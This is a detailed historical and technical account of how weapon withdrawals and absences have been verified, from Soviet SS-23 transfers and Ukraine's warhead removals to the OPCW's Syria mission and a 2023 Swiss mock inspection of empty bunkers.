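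Washington accused Moscow of bad faith, but the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that some American officials thought the missiles had simply got "lost". Bad faith seems more likely, since Soviet negotiators had pressed for the removal of West Germany's missiles without mentioning East Germany's, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

Better inspections of the declared bases would not have found these SS-23s. Podvig points out in *Verifying the Absence of Nuclear Weapons in a Field Exercise* that the treaty allowed inspections only at declared sites and had no procedure for visiting a suspicious undeclared site. He adds that neither side tried to hide facilities that were subject to inspection. The SS-23s are consistent with his claim, but only because the transfers had taken them outside the treaty.

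The Americans also lacked a good baseline of their own. *The SS-23 Issue* (Hyde, 1990), a statement by a Republican congressman, gives the Pentagon's public estimate in 1988 as "over 75" SS-23s. The Soviet Union declared 200 when it signed the treaty and another 39 when the treaty took effect. Because their estimate was so low, the Americans had no reason to think that a declaration of 239 was incomplete.

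An owner can thus reduce what it has to withdraw by giving part of the capability to the host, as Moscow originally intended to do in Cuba. Detecting this requires a baseline that covers the host's own holdings and any transfers in the years before the agreement.

The East German missiles had conventional warheads, and the United States later got the three countries to destroy the connecting sections that would have let SS-23s carry nuclear ones. Destroying the missiles themselves took much longer. In 1997 Bulgaria and Slovakia each still had a few, and according to Richter the last of the allies' missiles was destroyed in 2002. No INF inspector verified their destruction.

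### Pledges without inspectors

On 27 September 1991, a month after the failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range arms for use on the battlefield or at sea. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises in October, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992. These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives were political pledges without a treaty or inspections.

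By Handler's count, the American pledge meant eliminating at least 3,050 warheads. Bush declared all the planned withdrawals complete on 2 July 1992, just over nine months after announcing them. Removing the INF missiles under inspection had taken three years, although there were fewer of them.

The evidence for the American withdrawals is circumstantial but good, because it would have been hard to fake while keeping a usable force. Every American unit that handled nuclear weapons had to be certified, and Handler obtained the totals under the Freedom of Information Act. The Army had 139 certified units in 1991 and one in 1992. According to an Air Force squadron's history, the removal of nuclear weapons from Europe in those years was the largest movement of such weapons in American history.

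The published counts of warheads for the Lance, a short-range Army missile, don't match. In 1991 American officials said there were about 850 and that all of them would be destroyed. Department of Energy figures that Handler collected show 1,170 dismantled by 1997. Podvig and colleagues also note the discrepancy. It is not a sign of cheating, since the United States destroyed more warheads than it had promised to. Perhaps the first figure left out warheads in reserve or already retired, but Handler lists the discrepancy as an open question.

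A verifier who took 850 as the baseline, however, would have declared the job finished after counting 850 dismantled warheads, while 320 still existed. The figure was more than a quarter too low, even though it came from the owner, which had no obvious reason to understate it.

The Soviet and Russian pledges were harder to check. In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons*, a collection from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Handler notes that the Americans gave numbers without completion dates, while the Russians gave dates but little official data. Moscow promised to eliminate a third of its naval tactical warheads and half of those for aircraft and air defence. Nobody could check those cuts without knowing how many warheads Moscow had to begin with. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, from the Arms Control Association, reports that estimates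 of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700.

The range of estimates narrowed little over time. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, the US Assistant Secretary of State for Arms Control, spoke of "considerable concern" about whether Russia had kept its word. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* (2012) put Russia's remaining tactical warheads at between 2,000 and 6,000.

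Inspections might have narrowed these ranges, but they would have taken time to negotiate, and the Soviet Union was falling apart in the autumn of 1991. I would not call the missing verification a mistake, given how many weapons the pledges removed from the field, but it caused problems later, when people who had not been party to the pledges wanted proof.

### Korea: a host's word and an owner's silence

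South Korea was among the places the American pledge covered. The United States kept nuclear artillery shells and aircraft bombs there, and Seoul had been suggesting that they be removed, according to a memoir by Bush's national security adviser that Handler cites. In December 1991 President Roh Tae Woo announced on national television that no nuclear weapons remained in South Korea.

The United States neither confirmed nor denied this officially, following its policy on the presence of nuclear weapons at any particular place. The policy makes sense because an owner that confirms absence in one country invites questions about every country where it stays silent. In Korea, however, it meant that South Korea was vouching for the removal of weapons it had never controlled, while the United States, which knew, said nothing. North Korea, the state that most wanted to be sure, had no way to check.

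For a short time, inspections in Korea seemed possible. In January 1992 the two Koreas signed a Joint Declaration on the Denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula. Both promised not to make, possess, store or deploy nuclear weapons, and not to have plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. To verify this, each would inspect sites it chose on the other's territory, but both sides had to agree on the sites, so either could veto any visit. A joint commission was to work out the procedures.

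The commission started work in March 1992 but never agreed on the inspection rules. North Korea wanted to inspect all the American bases in the South and offered inspections of its nuclear centre at Yongbyon in return. South Korea wanted equal numbers of inspections on each side, including short-notice visits to sites the inspectors chose, such as military bases. North Korea refused to open its military sites, and the talks had failed by early 1993. That March, during a separate dispute with the IAEA over access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

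The North wanted to confirm that known bases did not hold a particular weapon, and a fixed list of places might have been enough for that. The South was looking for an undeclared programme that could be anywhere, so a fixed list was nearly useless to it. Both sides also faced an acute trade-off between transparency and security, because the inspectors would have come from an army that planned to attack the places they were visiting.

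American confirmation came slowly. In 2004 Rademaker said in an interview that in 2003 the United States had finished dismantling the warheads formerly in South Korea. In September 2005, nearly fourteen years after Roh's broadcast, the United States affirmed that it had no nuclear weapons on the Korean Peninsula, but only in a joint statement from talks among six countries including both Koreas.

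In July 2016 North Korea raised the issue again, demanding as a basic condition for its own denuclearisation that the United States publicly disclose any nuclear weapons at its bases in the South, remove them and verify their absence. Podvig and colleagues write that the lack of precise accounting had arguably undermined the original withdrawal. This may take the demand too much at face value. North Korea had carried out four nuclear tests by then, and it could ask for proof without believing that the weapons were there. But an inspection record from 1992 would have made the demand harder to use, and the United States had none to show. Researchers have since proposed ways to verify that such bases hold no nuclear weapons without revealing much else about them.

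### Ukraine: a host that wanted to know where the weapons went

When the Soviet Union broke up, it had an estimated 35,000 nuclear weapons. At least 22,000 of them were tactical, and another 3,200 were strategic warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Russia was to take them all back. It moved them itself, released little information and announced only afterward that it had finished.

Ukraine was willing to give up the weapons but wanted to know what happened to them. In February 1992 it complained that it had "no information" about the tactical weapons that Russia had already removed. This mattered more to Ukraine than to most hosts because the weapons were going to a much larger neighbour that might keep them and one day aim them at Ukraine. In March President Leonid Kravchuk halted the transfers, saying that he had no assurance that Russia was destroying the weapons.

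The halt led Kravchuk and Yeltsin to agree in April on a procedure that let Ukrainian observers monitor the shipments and the dismantling in Russia, and the transfers resumed. According to Handler's sources, the last tactical weapons left on 5 or 6 May 1992. Ukraine could bargain for proof because it could still stop the trains, but it lost leverage with every shipment. A host that wants to know what happens after removal therefore has to settle the terms before the last items leave.

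The strategic warheads took longer. Under the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus joined START, the US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and committed to eliminating the launchers on their territory within seven years. START inspections covered missiles and launchers, and the treaty's parties assumed that the warheads would be removed in the process. According to Podvig and colleagues, the protocol involved no discussion of how to remove the warheads or verify their removal. Ukraine pushed for compensation and for international experts to take part, but its 1993 agreements with Russia left transport and disassembly entirely to Russia.

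In January 1994 the presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine signed a Trilateral Statement, under which Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia in exchange for fuel for its nuclear power stations. The statement also allowed Ukrainian experts to monitor their shipment and dismantling. The United States received reports on the removals through its aid programme for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

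Podvig and colleagues found that none of these withdrawals was fully and directly verified. Ukraine is the hardest case for that finding because its experts had the right to follow actual warheads, which no INF inspector ever had. The finding still holds, but more because verification was incomplete than because it was indirect. Russia had taken some of the tactical weapons before Ukraine had any right to watch, and the monitoring was an arrangement between Russia and Ukraine that gave other states no access of their own.

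Other host states got less information. Belarus complained that it had little information about where its former weapons had gone or how Russia was destroying them. Kazakhstan did not learn until some time after independence that weapons-grade material remained at Degelen Mountain, part of the former Soviet nuclear test site. That material had never been on the list of things to remove.

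## Angola, Lebanon and Syria, 1988 to 2026: international bodies as verifiers

In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw about 50,000 soldiers from Angola, and both governments asked the United Nations to verify that the soldiers left. In 2005, after the Syrian army pulled out of Lebanon, UN officers verified that withdrawal too. In 2013 and 2014 the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, ran a joint mission to eliminate the Syrian government's chemical arsenal.

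In each case, the host accepted inspectors from an international body. Syria would probably not have given American inspectors the same access. But international inspectors still depend on the host for safe passage, and often for the list of places to visit.

### Angola: counting soldiers at the exits

Cuban troops had supported Angola's government since the 1970s against rebels backed by South Africa and the United States. South Africa made their departure a condition for accepting the independence of neighbouring Namibia. According to UN Peacekeeping, Angola and Cuba requested UN observers on 17 December 1988, five days before they signed the withdrawal agreement, and had already settled the arrangements with UN officials. Fidel Castro had refused UN inspectors in 1962, when Cuba was the host state. In 1988 the forces being withdrawn were Cuba's own, and the inspectors would work in Angola.

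The first UN Angola Verification Mission, UNAVEM I, began work on 3 January 1989 with 18 military observers, a week before the first 450 Cubans left. It later grew to 70 observers. They recorded all Cuban soldiers and equipment entering or leaving through four ports and Luanda airport, so they would also have noticed replacements arriving. The Secretary-General's report to the Security Council (in French) describes how observers watched these places 24 hours a day while two mobile teams made other checks. The mobile teams confirmed that Cuban units in the south had moved north on schedule before going home.

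The Cuban withdrawal took 865 days, an average of fewer than 60 soldiers a day, so a few dozen observers could keep up with it. This was possible only because the Cubans left through few ports and airports, and Angola and Cuba had told the UN which ones. The Secretary-General based the size of the mission on that information and warned that he might need more people if the Cubans used others.

Deseret News' *Last remaining Cuban troops leave Angola* reports that the last 116 Cuban soldiers flew out on 25 May 1991, as the head of the mission told journalists at the airport. They left 36 days before the deadline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cuba to Pull Its Last Troops Out of Angola*. A UN fact sheet puts the cost of the whole operation at $16.4 million.

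Counting at the exits showed how many Cubans had left, but knowing whether any remained depended on the baseline of 50,000, which the parties had supplied. Observers at the ports would have had difficulty detecting an error of a few hundred soldiers in that figure. However, Cuba had little reason to leave a few hundred behind. They would have needed supplies through the ports that the UN was watching, and the rebels would gladly have reported them. UNAVEM I had an easy case because Cuba and Angola were both willing to see the troops leave and an army is hard to hide.

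### Lebanon: 133 empty positions

In 2004, Security Council resolution 1559 required foreign forces to leave Lebanon, where Syria had kept troops and intelligence officers for years. On 26 April 2005, Syria notified the UN that it had withdrawn completely. The UN sent three military officers, with an interpreter and guards, to check. They had not watched the Syrians leave, so they had to verify afterward that the Syrians were gone.

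Annan (2005) passed the team's report to the Security Council in *Letter dated 23 May 2005 from the Secretary-General*. The team's officers began in Damascus, where the Syrian army gave them documents and a map of its former positions. The Lebanese army gave them its own maps. The officers compared the two sets and consulted foreign military attachés in Beirut. Their baseline therefore did not come from Syria alone, although the Syrian and Lebanese armies had worked together for years and still did.

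The team then visited 133 former positions in ten days, fixed each location by satellite navigation and took over 600 photographs. It concluded, "to the best of its ability", that Syrian troops and military assets had fully left, with the possible exception of a Syrian battalion near Deir Al-Ashayr, on the eastern border. Both armies' maps appeared to show the battalion inside Lebanon, but its commander pointed to a line of stone mounds and said that the border ran there. The two countries had never agreed on a border, so the team could not decide which country the battalion was in. The Syrian government had told the team that only border guards remained in the area, and then explained the battalion's presence by saying that it was short of border guards.

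The team could not check Qoussaya, a Palestinian-controlled area in the Bekaa valley where, according to reports, Syrian personnel or equipment might remain. A guard cocked his weapon and fired warning shots as the officers withdrew. The Lebanese state did not control the area, though neither Lebanon nor Syria had refused access. The team wrote that it could not verify the withdrawal there, but its conclusion lists only Deir Al-Ashayr as a possible exception when it should have included Qoussaya too.

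The departure of intelligence officers was harder to verify. The team found all of the Syrian intelligence service's former premises empty and concluded that none of the service's personnel remained "in known locations or in military uniform", but it could not be certain that the whole intelligence apparatus had gone. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Confirms the Pullout of Syrian Troops* noted that Syria had wanted a more clear-cut statement.

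The team advised against sending a larger mission because it would repeat the first team's work and still be unable to find people working in secret.

### Syria's declaration

In August 2013 a chemical attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, according to American intelligence. The Syrian government denied responsibility. To avert American air strikes, it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September and promised to give up its arsenal. Syria was both the owner and the host of the weapons, and it had accepted inspection in the middle of a civil war.

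OPCW inspectors arrived at the beginning of October. Some helped the Syrian authorities prepare their declaration, at Syria's request, while the rest planned how to verify it. According to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *OPCW completes first round of verification activities in Syria* (2013), Syria submitted the declaration three days before the deadline of 27 October. It never became public in full, but the website Al-Bab (2025) found from OPCW documents that it covered 41 facilities at 23 sites. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

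The OPCW worked as both adviser and inspector, and it usually checked what a member had declared. In Syria the urgent aim was to keep the weapons out of the war, so inspectors concentrated on destroying or removing the declared items. *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (Trapp 2015), a review that the OPCW commissioned from an outside consultant, accepts that work on the declaration should ideally have continued in parallel from the start. That work resumed systematically only in 2014.

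By 27 October inspectors had visited 21 of the 23 sites. Fighting kept them away from the other two. The OPCW sent only volunteers and kept its teams in the country small. Only a few staff got the multiple-entry visas that the convention requires, and those lasted six months.

Unlike a host's refusal, fighting that would have kept inspectors out whether or not the site held anything is not evidence either way. But the verifier needs to know independently that the danger is real, since a host could exaggerate it. The OPCW had help from the UN's security department and used satellite images to assess conditions at sites for itself.

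### A camera in place of an inspector

One of the two remaining sites was near Aleppo. Inspectors could not reach it, so the OPCW gave sealed video cameras with satellite positioning to Syrian personnel who could, and showed them how to use the cameras. In early November, the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *Mission Update* (2013) reported that the inspectors had authenticated where and when the pictures were taken. The pictures showed a building with extensive battle damage, and the inspectors confirmed Syria's declaration that the site had been dismantled and long abandoned. They had now verified 22 of the 23 sites.

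News reports differed over who had produced the evidence. Fox News' *Watchdog says Syria has shown evidence of abandoned chemical weapons site* presented it as footage that Syria had provided, while PRI (2013) emphasised the sealed cameras. Both descriptions are accurate, but the seal matters because an ordinary video from Syria could have shown a different building, contained old footage or been edited. A sealed camera stops its carrier from changing the recording or the position data unnoticed, provided that the seal holds. Inspectors can then compare the recorded coordinates with the declared ones, the recorded time with the agreed time, and the scene with the description in the declaration.

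This makes the footage good evidence that a particular camera was at a particular place and filmed certain things there, but weaker evidence about everything else. The person holding the camera decides where to point it, even with instructions, and may miss or avoid a side room. Inspectors watching the footage cannot take a sample or follow up an odd answer from a guard. The host also knows in advance when filming will happen and can clear the building first. The location could be faked too, because a nearby transmitter can send false signals to a satellite-positioning receiver, though that would have taken considerable effort for one ruined building.

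The method suited the Aleppo site because Syria claimed only that the factory was a wreck, which a camera can easily show. A camera would have been much less useful for showing that a working warehouse contained no nerve agent. Syria itself had also declared the site, and a government hiding chemicals would have done better to leave it off the list than to declare it and fake a film.

Trapp calls the cameras "an acceptable method" for places that inspectors could not safely reach, and says the OPCW had never used them before. Syrian officials have since visited sites in place of inspectors, with less equipment. According to *Syria's Unresolved Chemical Weapons Threat*, by the Israeli research centre Alma, representatives of the new Syrian government visited two high-priority sites near Latakia that were too dangerous for the OPCW, and sent it written reports.

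### Shipping the chemicals out

Destroying the chemicals in Syria during a war would have been too dangerous, so most of them went abroad. Syrian forces took them to the port of Latakia, where Danish and Norwegian cargo ships collected them. Warships from several countries, including Russia, China and Britain, escorted the cargo ships or gave other support. In an Italian port, crews transferred the mustard agent and DF, a main ingredient of the nerve agent sarin, to the American ship *Cape Ray*, which destroyed them at sea. Plants in Britain, Finland, Germany and the United States dealt with the remaining chemicals and the waste. According to Trapp, everything Syria had declared for removal had left the country by mid-August 2014.

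Inspectors tracked the chemicals using an inventory from their initial visits to the storage sites, reports on each movement, and paperwork from loading at Latakia, unloading abroad and final destruction. If any chemicals had disappeared on the way to the port, the recorded amounts would not have matched.

Inspectors usually take samples during the first inspection to confirm what the declared chemicals are. In Syria they postponed sampling until the chemicals were abroad. At Latakia they only screened a random selection, using a portable instrument that identifies a substance by the way it scatters light. In the months before sampling, someone could in principle have replaced an agent with something harmless. The later analysis would have shown this, but by then the missing agent could have been anywhere in Syria.

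Trapp concludes that the combined records gave adequate assurance that nobody had diverted any material. The OPCW reviewed the text before publication, so the conclusion is not fully independent. But the final stages took place in other countries, where several governments and commercial plants received the chemicals and had no shared interest in hiding a shortfall. This evidence was much stronger than the American count of canvas-covered missiles in 1962, because the verifiers had a list of items, checked them at both ends of the journey, and made sure they were destroyed.

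### Watching closed tunnels

Some of Syria's production facilities were in tunnels, and destroying them meant closing the tunnels. A closed tunnel can be reopened. The joint mission ended on 30 September 2014, and the OPCW could not keep inspectors at each entrance, so it installed remote monitoring systems to check that the tunnels stayed closed. The equipment remained in Syria after the destruction work, and lawyers had to determine what would happen to it.

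Sensors are a simple way to check whether a capability has returned, because they have to detect only whether a closed structure has stayed closed. But they cover only the tunnels that the OPCW knows about, so a government could resume production in another building.

The OPCW also used remote monitoring and recorded data in place of inspectors during some destruction work. Trapp considered the results reliable and recommended studying whether these methods could save money in routine inspections.

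### What the declaration left out

In April 2014, while chemicals were still leaving the country, OPCW experts who became known as the Declaration Assessment Team went to Damascus to review Syria's chemical weapons declaration. By November 2015 the team had made twelve visits, taken samples and interviewed leading figures from the weapons programme. Syria amended its declaration several times, and Al-Bab reports that the government later acknowledged the original was incomplete. Some omissions may have been accidental, but suspicion of deliberate concealment grew, and in 2016 the OPCW's director-general sharply criticised Syria.

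Over the years the OPCW listed 26 unresolved issues and could settle only seven. In a statement to the OPCW's Executive Council after the government fell, the director-general distinguished large amounts of chemical weapons that Syria might never have declared from weapons that it had declared but whose fate inspectors could not verify (OPCW 2024). A fuller declaration would solve the problem of undeclared weapons, but it would not show what had happened to declared items that were already gone when inspectors arrived.

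Chemical attacks after 2014 were the clearest public sign that Syria retained some chemical weapons capability. OPCW investigators established that chemical weapons had been used, but at first had no mandate to name the perpetrators. A joint OPCW-UN body did so from 2015, and in June 2018 the OPCW's members gave the organisation that task for cases the joint body had not covered. The OPCW found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine, according to *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*, an agency report in the Hindustan Times.

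The sarin findings bear more directly on Syria's declaration than the chlorine findings do. Chlorine has ordinary industrial uses, and a country can lawfully hold it, so a chlorine attack breaks the convention without showing that the government concealed a stockpile in 2013. Sarin has no such uses, and to use it in 2017 Syria must either have kept something back when it handed over its sarin ingredients in 2014 or have rebuilt part of its programme by making or acquiring more. Both would violate the convention.

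In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, declare any weapons it still had, and resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the member states suspended several of its rights in the organisation, including its vote. This was the strongest penalty the OPCW had imposed, but it did not help inspectors find the missing weapons.

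### After Assad

Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors to look for what he had left. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (May 2026) compares 26 declared locations with more than 100 others that may have been involved in chemical weapons work. Inspectors visited more than 20 places from March 2025 to May 2026. They thought at least four of these might be locations Syria should have declared.

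Multiplying that proportion by the number of suspected sites would not reliably predict another 20 or so, because the OPCW did not choose where to go at random and its teams also visited some declared sites. Security and mines affected the order of visits. The hundred locations are leads of varying quality, and many may turn out to be irrelevant.

In August 2025 inspectors took samples from decaying buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. Further samples from the same barrels in January 2026 contained another agent. In October 2025 the UK government's *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* referred to evidence of nerve agent at a previously undeclared site.

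In May 2026, a team visiting high-priority sites on the northern coast and in central Syria found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. The Syrian authorities counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, according to Karabacak's *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (2026). Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The authorities also detained 18 people they linked to the old programme.

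In June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August it destroyed 42 aerial bombs while OPCW inspectors verified the work. This was the first destruction of Syrian chemical weapons that the OPCW had verified since 2014. The United States described the bombs as empty at a Security Council meeting in early September (UN, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). Syria had counted 54 bombs in May. The other 12 may have been awaiting destruction at the second storage site, in Homs, or the May count may have been too high.

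In July the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights. By October Syria had handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Its foreign minister said that mines, damaged buildings and missing records were slowing the search. On 24 November the OPCW's director-general told member states that earlier in the month a team had identified what it believed to be more equipment from the programme, as Ibrahim (2026) reported in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

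Syria's willingness to cooperate has not solved every problem of access. OPCW staff left Syria in March 2026 because of threats in the region and returned some weeks later. Syria's ambassador told the Security Council that Israeli attacks had sometimes forced visits to be cancelled. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location that had already been reported to the OPCW. The Syrian army opened an investigation, but in May 2026 the OPCW was still waiting for its findings. Continuity of knowledge is as important for newly discovered items as for declared ones, and a government that controls only part of its territory may be unable to maintain it.

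### A sound removal and a false declaration

The later discoveries are evidence that Syria's declaration was incomplete, not that the removal failed, although they are sometimes cited against the whole verification operation of 2013 and 2014. Every chemical that Syria declared and shipped out in 2014 was destroyed, and none of the munitions found in 2026 came from that cargo. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. This evidence could not show that the declaration was complete, but people on social media claimed that Syria no longer had chemical weapons.

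The May discoveries do not establish when the bombs and rockets, which are of the types used in 2013 and 2017, were made. They might have been in storage since before Syria's original declaration, in which case Syria lied in it, or the government might have made some of them afterwards, restoring a capability after the inspectors had finished. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, took the discoveries as confirmation that the old government had "withheld information and unsuccessfully attempted to mislead" his organisation, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. The documents and detained officials may make it possible to date the individual weapons.

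Arias was right that the deception failed, in the sense that the OPCW never accepted the declaration as accurate and complete. Russia had accused the OPCW of prolonging the case for political reasons, and repeated the charge in September 2026. That charge is hard to sustain now that the discoveries have justified the OPCW's doubts. But the OPCW succeeded only in withholding its approval. It did not find these munitions in more than ten years under Assad, even though the assessment team visited sites, took samples and interviewed scientists.

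The inspectors used much the same methods after 2024, but the people who controlled the archives and the sites no longer wanted to protect the programme. In Iraq, too, the most important disclosure about biological weapons came after a defection. An international verifier can tell from inconsistencies that a declaration is false without knowing where the missing items are. To find them it needs informants, records or luck, and a hostile host can block access to informants and records for as long as it stays in power.

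## Field tests of proving absence, 2018 to 2025

In 2016, North Korea demanded proof that the American bases in the South held no nuclear weapons, but the two sides had no agreed way to provide it. Two years later, Podvig and colleagues proposed a form of absence verification that could have given them one.

### Checking the place instead of the weapon

A verifier needs an information barrier to confirm that an object being dismantled is a real warhead without learning its design. The barrier is an instrument that measures the warhead but displays only a yes or a no. Podvig and colleagues count such barriers among the hardest problems in disarmament. Inspectors checking that a vault is empty don't need them, and can also use cruder methods. A host that says a box holds no weapon has little reason to stop inspectors from passing radiation through it, but an owner would be unlikely to allow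 that with a real warhead.

How much an empty place proves depends on how far the removal has gone. Few nuclear weapons are ready to fire in peacetime, apart from American and Russian land-based long-range missiles and most of their submarine missiles. Bombs are usually stored at the air base. Taking weapons off their launchers therefore changes little for most types, so a meaningful removal must also take the warheads off the base. Even that is easy to reverse. Russia says it keeps its shorter-range weapons in central storage, but its troops could quickly return them to the bases.

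Removing the storage infrastructure slows a return. Russian troops can probably keep nuclear weapons outside a store for days or even weeks, but then have to move them somewhere suited to long-term storage. Building new vaults takes time and is hard to hide from satellites. A return is slower still if the whole base closes. Greenham Common, an English air base that had housed American cruise missiles, closed in 1993 and later became a public park.

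An owner can also convert the aircraft or launchers. Between 2007 and 2011 the United States altered all its B-1B bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. To reverse this, it would have to modify the aircraft again, train crews and certify the whole system.

All of these steps can be reversed. Podvig and colleagues see some advantage in that, because a government may give up more if it can change its mind later. But the verifier has to keep checking that the steps haven't been reversed.

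### A mock inspection in Switzerland

UNIDIR tested the idea on 8 March 2023 with the Swiss Armed Forces, the Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory, Princeton University and Open Nuclear Network, a group that analyses satellite images. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) gives the fullest account. In the scenario, Russia and the United States had agreed to move their shorter-range nuclear weapons from military bases to central storage sites. At the time, the United States had about 230 such weapons, roughly 100 of them in Europe, and Russia had about 1,800. Neither side had to declare how many it had. Inspectors would only visit the storage sites at the bases and confirm they were empty.

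The Swiss army provided a disused air-defence base near Menzingen. The base measures about 600 by 400 metres, similar in size to the fenced area of an active nuclear store, and has 16 launch pads and 32 hardened bunkers. Six people played the inspectors, six the hosts and six the observers. Members of the Swiss Armed Forces led the hosts.

The organisers adapted their inspection protocol from New START and from the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which already dealt with forces stationed in another country. If the owner and the host are different states, both provide escorts, but the owner answers for compliance. The inspectors give at least 24 hours' notice of where they will enter the country and name the site only after they arrive. Within an hour of the site being named, the host must stop moving any container or vehicle large enough to hold a weapon. It then normally has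 nine hours to get the inspectors to the site.

The host marks each building on a site diagram as a possible weapon store or as auxiliary. The inspectors may walk the site to check the diagram, enter two of the possible stores, and select up to three covered objects for closer examination. If a cheating host kept all its weapons in one of 32 similar bunkers, inspectors choosing two at random would have only a 1 in 16 chance of opening the right one.

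Choosing sites works the same way. Russia has about 35 base-level stores. If it secretly kept weapons at three of them, inspectors who visited five stores at random would have about a 38% chance of visiting at least one of the three, rising to about 65% with ten visits. These figures assume that the host can't empty a site before inspectors arrive, and that inspectors recognise what they find.

### What the inspectors found

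Two groups of inspectors walked the site in a little over an hour and found that the diagram left out a guard post, a shelter for 12 people, a half-buried room labelled "Bierhalle" and a bunker that looked identical to the declared stores. The hosts said this bunker belonged to the launch control system and refused to open it. The inspectors measured the door, photographed it with an instant camera and recorded a formal challenge. They also challenged another bunker, which the hosts had marked as auxiliary, and noted that some garages could in principle hold weapons.

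Podvig concludes that inspectors should be able to enter any building inside the perimeter, with the host covering whatever is secret. This would stop a host from hiding weapons in a building by labelling it auxiliary, which the tested rules allowed. It would also be harder for a host with real secrets to comply with. The refusals at Menzingen were scripted, so the exercise could not show whether a real base commander would accept the change.

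The inspectors compared everything in the two bunkers they entered with the hosts' floor plans. They found radiators, generators, empty wooden boxes and two hygrometers that were missing from the plans. A wooden frame under a tarpaulin represented a bomb vault, and the hosts pushed the cloth inwards from both sides to show there was no room for a warhead. That left two closed containers, a plastic box nearly two and a half metres long and a metal cylinder.

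The protocol allowed only size and radiation measurements on these containers, but the participants also tried simpler tests. One inspector partly lifted the pallet under the plastic box and judged that the box weighed less than 100 kilograms, which strongly suggested that it held no nuclear weapon. Both containers sounded empty when a host tapped on them. Podvig calls visual inspection "surprisingly effective", though many of these tests depend on the host's help.

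He also argues that inspections rarely uncover violations directly, and that reluctance to cooperate has been the most reliable sign of a violation. Iraq is a reason for caution, since Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors after his weapons programmes had stopped.

### Testing closed containers for radiation

The organisers had decided in advance that the inspectors would select the box and the cylinder for radiation tests. The tests used stand-ins in four other bunkers, two for neutrons and two for gamma rays. Spiez Laboratory had put radioactive material in one container of each pair, and the inspectors did not know which.

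According to *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe* (Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, 2023), the team needed two instruments because uranium emits far fewer neutrons than plutonium. A simple counter can pick up plutonium's neutrons, but the team looked for uranium by its gamma rays.

The neutron counter was a tube of helium-3 gas surrounded by polyethylene. The inspectors first ran it for 150 seconds without the container nearby and recorded a background of 13 counts. Radiation arrives at random, so repeated measurements of an average of B counts will typically vary by about √B. The team set its alarm at four times this variation above the background:

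B + 4√B = 13 + 4√13 ≈ 27.4, which they rounded up to 28

To detect gamma rays, the researchers used a sodium iodide crystal connected to a small computer that saved no data. After measuring the background, they placed a strong caesium-137 source behind the container to measure how much radiation it blocked, so that they would notice if a host used lead to hide uranium. They then removed the source and measured the container alone. The computer compared the counts in two energy ranges, 300–500 kiloelectronvolts for plutonium and 950–1,050 for uranium, each with its own alarm level.

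| Bunker | Contents of the container | Measurement | Time | Counts | Alarm level | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Nothing | Neutrons | 150 s | 45 | 28 | Anomaly |
| 202 | Californium-252 | Neutrons | 150 s | 4,485 | 28 | Anomaly |
| 204 | Nothing | Gamma rays, plutonium range | 450 s | 130 above background | 146 | Absence confirmed |
| 205 | Depleted uranium | Gamma rays, uranium range | 300 s | 1,744 above background | 52 | Anomaly |

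Both instruments easily detected the hidden material. The depleted uranium was equivalent to 11 or 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium for this measurement. But neither container had substantial shielding, so these results are little evidence of whether the instruments would detect a weapon that a host tried to conceal.

The empty containers caused more trouble, and the one in Bunker 201 failed the test. When the team measured the bunker again after the exercise, with all the sources gone, they got only 1.5 counts. Lepowsky and colleagues concluded that neutrons had leaked in from the californium in the bunker next door. The inspectors could not move the container, so they had taken the background reading outdoors, where it did not include those neutrons. A reading inside the bunker would have given a background of about 45 and an alarm level of about 72, and the container would have passed.

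The outdoor reading also made the test less sensitive than it should have been. Without the leak, the background inside the bunker was only about a tenth of the level outside, so the alarm level would have been about 7 counts. With the alarm at 28, a weak source that produced 20 counts would not have triggered it.

The gamma test on the other empty container also came close to a false alarm. The inspectors had pointed the detector at the bunker wall for the background reading and towards the doors for the measurement. The background probably differed between the two directions, and a difference of 7% was enough to bring the result within 16 counts of the alarm level. Other materials can also produce counts in the plutonium range, as the depleted uranium in Bunker 205 did, with more than 10,000 counts from a container that held no plutonium.

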